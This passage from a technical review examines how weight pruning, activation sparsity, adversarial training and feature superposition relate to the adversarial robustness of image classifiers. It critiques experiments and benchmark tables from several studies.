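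The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained two small networks on MNIST, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5, and two larger networks on CIFAR-10. As they removed more weights, robustness to both kinds of attack rose and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. An already compressed LeNet-5 with 99 percent of its weights removed was 67.9 percent accurate under a one-step attack, compared with 78.9 percent for the dense network.

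They also varied activation sparsity on MNIST by adding an L1 penalty on unit outputs. The table gives the share of inactive units feeding the last layer, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1, and the average distance that DeepFool, an l₂ attack, had to move an image.

| Network | Units off (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM accuracy (%) | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3 | 98.2 | 28.6 | 1.32 |
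| LeNet-300-100 | 75.9 | 98.3 | 39.9 | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.3 | 99.1 | 73.9 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 77.3 | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 67.4 | 2.08 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it can't explain the rise and fall. But the attacks were weak. Both l∞ attacks took a single gradient step, and ten steps did far more damage to Sooksatra and colleagues' uncapped MNIST network at the same budget. The l₂ attacks were iterative, but some ResNets resisted DeepFool, which suggests that the attack failed, because DeepFool doesn't limit the size of its perturbations. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) adds that one perturbation budget and one pruning method are not enough to support a general conclusion.

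*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) also reports that removing filters or layers improves the robustness of networks trained in the ordinary way. Jordao and Pedrini attribute the improvement to regularization and reduced capacity.

#### A domain-generalization test

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) found much larger gains. The researchers wanted image classifiers that also work on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons. They learned which weights to keep in a trained network, favouring those whose gradients had the same sign across the training domains, and left the weights they kept at their original values. The table gives accuracy in percent on the PACS dataset under a projected gradient descent attack, before pruning and with 80 percent of the weights removed.

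| Budget ε | Steps | Familiar domains, dense → sparse | Unseen domain, dense → sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 96.0 → 96.2 | 84.4 → 85.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 5 | 81.0 → 91.4 | 61.7 → 75.9 |
| 1/255 | 5 | 65.0 → 85.0 | 46.1 → 65.0 |
| 2/255 | 10 | 35.5 → 69.3 | 24.4 → 46.2 |
| 4/255 | 10 | 15.7 → 40.7 | 11.7 → 21.9 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 5.7 → 12.4 | 4.4 → 4.1 |

On a second dataset, OfficeHome, the sparse network was also more robust to most of the attacks, although its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower on familiar domains.

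The robustness tests include no AutoAttack, gradient-free attack or adaptive attack, so gradient masking could explain part of the gain. At ε = 8/255, the sparse network scored 71.5 percent on familiar domains under a one-step attack but only 12.4 percent under a ten-step attack. One could check for masking by testing the sparse network on perturbations made for the dense one, since the sparse network's remaining weights are the same as in the dense network.

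Sazdar and colleagues hypothesize that the deleted weights were ones an attacker could exploit. But learning which weights to keep is also extra training that the dense network didn't get. To separate the effect of this training from that of sparsity, they would need to attack a network pruned to the same level by another method, with similar clean accuracy.

### Pruning adversarially trained networks

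Ye and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* that adversarial training needs a much larger network than ordinary training. They could not get both high clean accuracy and robustness by training a small network from scratch, even when its starting weights came from a large one. They instead started with a large network and combined adversarial training with pruning.

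*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks stayed most robust when they were adversarially trained both before and after pruning. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), reports similar findings by other researchers that compression can preserve robustness if the method accounts for it, but may reduce it otherwise.

Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, also use the robust loss to decide which weights to delete. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* describes the procedure:

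1. Start with an adversarially trained network and give each weight an importance score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and temporarily set the rest to zero.
3. Attack this sparse network and adjust the scores, but not the weights, to lower its loss on the perturbed inputs. Since keeping or deleting a weight is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful slope, the method uses an approximate gradient.
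4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, delete the weights with the lowest scores and resume adversarial training.

HYDRA can keep a small weight if the network's robustness to attacks depends on it, whereas magnitude pruning would delete it. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, a later method, learns how many weights to remove from each layer as well as which ones.

#### A common benchmark

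*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) compared ten unstructured and four structured pruning methods under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after unstructured pruning. RADMM is Ye and colleagues' method. FlyingBird prunes and restores weights during training, so it has no separate dense starting network.

| Method | Before pruning | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
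|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| FlyingBird | | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |

HARP and FlyingBird perform best, and both adjust how much they remove from each layer. LAMP adds this adjustment to magnitude pruning with almost no extra computation, and at 99 percent sparsity it beat five of the ten specialized methods. Liu and colleagues note that LAMP also avoids removing weights from units that have few left, so fewer units lose all their connections. The benchmark doesn't show whether this helps make LAMP robust.

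The ranking of methods depends on the starting networks as well as the pruning. At 90 percent sparsity, HARP was more robust than RADMM but had lost 4.1 points from its starting level, while RADMM had lost only 0.7. The ranking also depends on the attack budget. Among the top three methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird against those around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

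Structured pruning, which removes whole filters, generally gave lower robust accuracy than removing individual weights at the same sparsity. At 90 percent sparsity, HARP's robust accuracy on this network was 41.6 percent for filters and 45.4 percent for weights. TwinRep was an exception, with 44.3 percent for filters and 42.9 percent for weights.

Piras and colleagues also found that earlier papers had often overestimated robustness. Of the 26 methods in their survey, the original papers had tested only nine with AutoAttack, often on just a few networks. For the methods they could compare, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own. Stronger attacks probably explain much of the difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the sparsity levels did not always match. They also had trouble reproducing some methods, and their results for two of them differed from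 the published ones by about 5 and 15 points.

### Certified robustness after pruning

Deleting weights can make a network easier to verify. Suppose a ReLU unit has one weight of 1 and ten weights of 0.1, and a perturbation can change each input by 0.1. Interval bounds allow the pre-activation to move by 0.1 × (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.2. If it starts at −0.15, it can rise to 0.05, so the unit is unstable. Without the ten small weights, it can move by only 0.1. If it still starts at −0.15, it can't rise above −0.05, and the verifier can treat the unit as always off.

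*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) reports that pruning generally improved certified robustness in ReLU networks, and attributes the improvement to greater ReLU stability, which tightens the verifier's bounds. Some pruned networks matched the dense originals in both clean and certified accuracy. As with Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty, though, a network that is easier to verify does not necessarily have fewer harmful perturbations.

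In reinforcement learning, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights from a fixed network never weakens a certificate based on its global Lipschitz bound. Such a certificate can favor a useless network, because a network with no weights left gives the same output for every input and is therefore perfectly stable. The guarantee no longer applies once training resumes, since the remaining weights can grow. In experiments with simulated robots, one robot's robustness rose until about 40 percent of the weights were pruned, while another's collapsed beyond 50 percent.

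### Comparing like with like

One comparison in the benchmark comes close to isolating the effect of the number of weights. HARP used the same training method at each sparsity level, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Network and dataset | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.4, 45.4 | 83.4, 45.7 | 83.1, 45.5 |
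| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 80.7, 42.8 | 80.3, 41.2 | 79.4, 42.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.0, 45.4 | 92.8, 46.0 | 93.4, 34.4 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 92.7, 44.0 | 92.3, 44.2 | 90.6, 44.4 |

Reducing the remaining weights from 10 percent to 1 percent changed robust accuracy by less than one point in three of the four cases. In the fourth, robust accuracy fell by 11 points even though clean accuracy rose slightly, which fits Guo and colleagues' warning that robustness can fail before clean accuracy does. The extra sparsity did not make any of these networks clearly more robust.

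The comparison with dense networks is harder to interpret. At 90 percent sparsity, a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP had 4.1 points less robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than its dense starting network, but 2.1 points more clean accuracy. Some of the loss in robust accuracy may come from a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy rather than from having fewer weights.

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) claim in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that weight sparsity improves robustness in adversarially trained networks. Their main table supports this only in part. Under a 100-step attack, pruned networks were more robust than the dense originals in 14 of 19 cases on Tiny ImageNet but in only 4 of 31 on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks also had an extra round of adversarial training, so the gains may not come from sparsity.

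Other experiments compare networks that have similar numbers of weights but got those weights in different ways. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* describes tests in which a pruned large network was more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of weights. Wang and colleagues found that a pruned network was more robust when it inherited its weights from a large robust network than when it kept the same connections but started from random weights. The inherited weights had already benefited from training in a larger network, so neither result shows that small networks lack the capacity to be robust. Wang and colleagues also cite later work that found small subnetworks that could train robustly on their own. That work attributed Ye and colleagues' failure to find such subnetworks to the learning-rate schedule.

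None of these comparisons fixes training, clean accuracy and the number of weights at once. At 90 percent sparsity, the RADMM and FlyingBird ResNet-18 networks have the same number of weights and nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (80.5 and 80.7 percent), but FlyingBird's robust accuracy is 2.8 points higher. Evidently, robustness can depend on which weights remain and how the network was trained, even when the number of weights is the same. The benchmark does not report how many units were active, so it can't show whether reviving or removing inactive units would have made any of these networks more robust.

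## Whether robustness produces sparsity, and whether sparse features harm robustness

Researchers studying pruning and sparse-activation defences make a network sparser, then test whether it has become more robust. But training could also make a network insensitive to small changes first, and sparsity could follow from that. Peng and colleagues use this idea to explain why ordinary training switches so many units off.

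### From flat minima to sparse gradients

Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Earlier research suggests that this noise drives the weights away from sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and towards flat ones, where it barely affects the loss. Changing an early layer's weights also changes the hidden features that later layers receive, so at a flat minimum the later layers must tolerate small changes in their inputs. Peng and colleagues call this tolerance implicit adversarial robustness.

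Switching units off is one way to achieve it, because an inactive unit passes no gradient back. Take an MLP block with input x, incoming weights K and unit outputs h. Let g hold the slopes of the loss with respect to h. Multiplying each entry of g by the slope of that unit's activation function gives η, the gradient at the pre-activations. The main theorem then follows in four steps, given here for a network that processes each example as a single vector:

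1. The measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the second derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. A lower trace means a flatter minimum.
2. For cross-entropy loss, if the network's predicted probabilities match the data, the trace roughly equals the squared length of the weight gradient, averaged over training examples.
3. The gradient for K is ηxᵀ, which has squared length ‖η‖²‖x‖². The gradient for the outgoing weights has squared length ‖u‖²‖h‖², where u is the gradient at the block's output.
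4. These weights are only some of the network's weights, so their share cannot exceed the total:

trace ≥ sum over blocks of the average of (‖η‖²‖x‖² + ‖u‖²‖h‖²)

If training lowers the trace, the right-hand side has to stay low too. Layer normalization just before the block fixes ‖x‖² at the input width d, so only ‖η‖² can shrink in the first term. With ReLU, the average of ‖η‖² is the average number of active units times their average squared slope in g. If d is 768 and the average squared slope is 10⁻⁶, 1,536 active units contribute about 1.2 to the trace, while 83 contribute about 0.06.

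### Other ways to reach a flat minimum

The theorem does not make sparsity necessary, because ‖η‖² also falls if the slopes in g shrink. In a vision transformer, Peng and colleagues found that these slopes grew during training, which counts against this alternative. But in T5 they dropped quickly and then levelled off, so smaller slopes may explain part of the flatness there. A network that fits its training examples almost perfectly also has tiny slopes, regardless of how many units are active.

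In most layers of both models, the slopes for active units were about as large as those for all units, or larger. This mostly rules out the alternative explanation that the active units are the ones with small slopes.

Another alternative to sparsity matters only for the modified blocks that Peng and colleagues designed. These blocks add a trainable bias, the zeroth bias, to their input, which adds the term ‖Kᵀη‖² to the right-hand side. This term could be small without sparsity if η pointed in directions that Kᵀ shrinks. The eigenvalues of KKᵀ show how unevenly Kᵀ stretches different directions. For 3,072 units and 768 inputs, random matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue at initialization is only about 9 times the smallest non-zero one. After training, the non-zero eigenvalues in each layer of a modified vision transformer still lay within a factor of 300 of each other. In deep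 layers, at least 70 percent of them lay within a factor of 80, which narrowed to about 40 late in training. The eigenvalues were similarly spread in T5's decoder but more scattered in its encoder.

This spectral concentration closes only part of the gap. Three quarters of the 3,072 eigenvalues are zero, so η could lie partly in directions that Kᵀ maps to zero. Peng and colleagues think this is unlikely, because earlier layers would then get no gradient, but they leave residual connections, which give the gradient another path, to future work.

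The theory has a more serious problem with transformers, which apply the same weights to many tokens and add up the resulting gradients. If two tokens have the same x but opposite η, their contributions cancel, and the weight gradient is zero even though units are active on both. Peng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training adds separate random noise to the weights for each token. Ordinary training adds no such noise, so the strongest form of the theory does not apply to the transformers whose sparsity it was meant to explain.

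### Tests of the theory

The best evidence comes from an experiment that separates zero slopes from zero outputs. Peng and colleagues designed an activation function with a flat stretch of width 3, where units output 1.6 or −1.6, and trained vision transformers with it on CIFAR-10. In most layers, at least 70 percent of the activations ended up on the flat stretch. Training therefore seems to favour zero slopes even when the outputs are far from zero, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

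They also tried to make ordinary models sparser. Besides the zeroth bias, their modified blocks use an activation function that outputs ((z + 1)² − 1)/2 for positive z and zero otherwise. Its slope for positive z is z + 1, which encourages lower pre-activations in active units during training. They kept the scale factors in layer normalization at 1 or above. Each arrow in the table points from the ordinary model to the modified one.

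| Model and data | Active units, average during training (%) | Active units, final test (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 10.4 → 4.6 | 8.7 → 5.5 | accuracy 77.35 → 76.77% |
| T5-Base, C4 web text | 30.2 → 15.3 | 29.9 → 18.0 | test loss 4.88 → 4.78 |

The changes worked as intended, but each result comes from one run and combines several modifications. Without the limit on normalization, the vision transformer's share of active units fell by only about 20 percent. The ordinary T5's share of active units was also about 11 times that of the T5 Li and colleagues trained, so the amount of sparsity must depend heavily on details outside the theory. Applying the changes to finished models lowered T5's share of active units from 29.9 to 19.9 percent, but it raised the vision transformer's from 8.7 to 10.2 percent and reduced its accuracy by almost three points.

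### Hidden features are not inputs

None of these experiments involves attacks on the network's inputs. Peng and colleagues measure robustness by the Euclidean length of the loss gradient with respect to the hidden features. That gradient can be small while the gradient with respect to the input is large, if the first layers magnify changes to the input.

A network can be vulnerable to an l∞ attack even when its input gradient has a small Euclidean length. An ImageNet image typically has 150,528 pixel values. If a gradient of Euclidean length 0.1 is spread evenly over them, its l1 norm is about 39. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can then raise the loss by about 0.6.

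Peng and colleagues acknowledge that changes to shared weights produce correlated changes in the hidden features, so tolerating these correlated changes does not protect a network against everything an attacker can do. Ordinary image classifiers go through the same kind of noisy training and still lose almost all their accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks. If the theory is right, sparsity indicates a fairly weak kind of robustness.

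### Sparse input gradients after l∞ training

Adversarial training does make the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input sparser. A saliency map displays this gradient as an image to show which pixels most affect a prediction. The maps of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks show outlines and are mostly dark.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this sparsity to the norm that limits the attack. The damage from a small l∞ attack depends on the l1 norm of the gradient, while the damage from an l2 attack depends on its Euclidean length. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their l1 norms are 1 and about 1.41. Training against l∞ attacks therefore favours the sparse gradient, while training against l2 attacks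 favours neither.

They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. The training objective is the ordinary loss, plus ε times a penalty on how much the output can change within the budget, plus weight decay. As the data and the width grow and both penalties shrink at suitable rates, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, they approach one that minimizes

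average l1 norm of the gradient + α × complexity

where complexity is the smallest weight-decay cost of representing the function, and α is the limiting ratio of the two penalties. Adversarial training thus acts as a tie-breaker. In a two-dimensional example, Lunk and colleagues made the labels in a central square completely random, so that any boundary there was equally accurate. Training against l∞ attacks gave boundaries parallel to the axes, where the gradient has one non-zero entry, and training against l2 attacks gave roughly diagonal ones.

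The theorem assumes that training finds the best weights, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses. It also covers only shallow networks and vanishing budgets, so the effect has to be tested experimentally in deeper networks. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and examined published ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. In both cases, larger l∞ budgets lowered the l1 norm of the input gradient and put more of its entries below a fixed threshold.

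The number of entries below a threshold also rises if every entry shrinks, but Hoyer sparsity ignores overall size. It is 0 if all entries have equal magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. Hoyer sparsity rose with the l∞ budget too. With l2 training on CIFAR-10, the l1 norm changed, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly. Weight decay alone had almost no effect on Hoyer sparsity. This contrast is good evidence that the l∞ budget causes the sparsity.

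"Sparse" is relative here. In a test closer to the theorem, where a network with a single hidden layer of 4,096 units was trained to distinguish frogs from ships, adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20. A vector of 3,072 independent normal values would score about 0.21. In the ImageNet networks, many gradient entries were very small, but very few were exactly zero.

A sparse input gradient is also weak evidence of how many units are active. In the four-unit network, h₁ and h₂ are both on at (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient is (0, 2) because their contributions to its x₁ component cancel. At (0, 0.5) only h₁ is on, yet the gradient is denser, at (1, 1).

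### What adversarial training does to activations

Testing whether robustness makes the units themselves sparser requires comparing activations in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) makes this comparison for ResNets and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It counts feature maps (the outputs of one channel across the image) in which at least 95 percent of the values are above a threshold for every image in the dataset.

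With both l2 and l∞ training, adversarially trained networks had more of these always-dense maps in every architecture and dataset, and larger training budgets usually produced more of them. By this measure, adversarial training makes activations denser, the opposite of what one would expect if networks resisted attacks by switching units off.

Carletti and colleagues see this as a loss of capacity, since a ReLU that is always on has no effect. They also found more redundant maps (those with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to another map). The two findings overlap, because dense maps tend to have high cosine similarity. For example, two maps whose values all lie between 1 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, whatever their patterns.

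The study does not count dead units, and a network could gain always-on and dead units at the same time. It also measures the ResNets only at the ends of blocks, after the skip connection has added earlier outputs, so units inside the blocks may behave differently. Müller, Eckert and colleagues counted inactive units in an adversarially trained network, but not in an ordinarily trained one for comparison.

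### Sparse features and superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a different kind of sparsity, in which each feature is absent from most of the data, makes networks easier to attack. They study a small network that compresses such features into fewer hidden dimensions than there are features and is trained to reconstruct them.

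Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, share one hidden dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, the recovery is perfect, but if both equal 1, h is 0 and the network loses both. If the features occur independently, this happens on 25 percent of inputs when each is present half the time, but on only 1 percent when each is present 10 percent of the time. Sharing a dimension therefore causes fewer errors when features are sparse, and trained networks represent more of them in each dimension.

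An attacker can cause collisions deliberately. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (0.93, 0.07), a distance of about 0.1, lowers the recovered x₁ from 1 to 0.86. If each feature had its own dimension, a change of the same size could lower it only to 0.9. In a larger network, the attacker can change many features at once, each of which overlaps slightly with the target.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, varying how often each feature was present, from 10 percent of the time to always. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. For attacks calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With the gradient attack used in their main experiments, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped where features formed opposite pairs like the one above. A review,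 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that vulnerability increases more than threefold as superposition forms, for perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs, so the correlation alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. A second experiment held the sparsity of the data fixed and compared ordinary with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, and it roughly halved the average overlap between features in the pair of networks examined in detail. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

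#### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can count the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. They trained the autoencoders on published ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with various l2 budgets. (They call the networks ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of ResNet-50.) With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation.

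Carletti and colleagues found that, among ImageNet networks from the same published collection, the more robust ones had more redundant feature maps. This redundancy suggests a possible explanation, because an autoencoder can reconstruct two channels with one feature if they carry nearly the same signal, whether or not other features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images.

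| Layer | Clean | FGSM (one step) | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Projected gradient descent nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, which is consistent with the attack working by activating many overlapping features. But an autoencoder may also use more features for any activations unlike those it trained on. Counting active features on images with random noise the same size as the attack's perturbation would help distinguish these explanations.

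#### Sparse features are not sparse units

These results concern feature sparsity (how rarely a feature appears in the data) rather than activation sparsity (how many units are off), so they do not mean that networks with sparse activations are easier to attack. With 100 features, each present in 10 percent of inputs, a typical input contains about ten. If 20 hidden units each respond to all 100 features, nearly every unit is non-zero on nearly every input, even though the features are 90 percent sparse. A layer with 100 ReLU units, one for each feature, would have 90 percent sparse activations and no superposition.

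Dead units could still affect robustness by reducing the number of dimensions. If 6 of the 20 hidden units died and the network kept all 100 features, the number of features per dimension would rise from 5 to about 7. The experiments with small networks do not test this, because their hidden units have no activation function and cannot die in this way.

#### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

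Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted effective features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the count is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Four equally used features count as 4, while four with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent count as about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of units gives the level of superposition.

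The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the task and the size of the network. The number up to doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60 percent with ten. On MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

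Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks without it to use fewer features. This contradicts the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but superposition may still contribute to vulnerability. A network could store more features and be harder to attack if the features were arranged to interfere less with each other. Their feature count also depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features, and they recommend using it only for comparisons.

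*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports the more limited claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and does not conclude that vulnerability requires it. In small networks and vision transformers, it finds that the way features overlap helps predict which classes are vulnerable and which attacks transfer between networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that the evidence from deep networks is indirect, because it comes from correlating attacks on the input with overlaps in the final classification layer, without recovering the features in between. Bereska and colleagues suggest testing the link more directly by limiting superposition through the network's design and measuring whether robustness changes.
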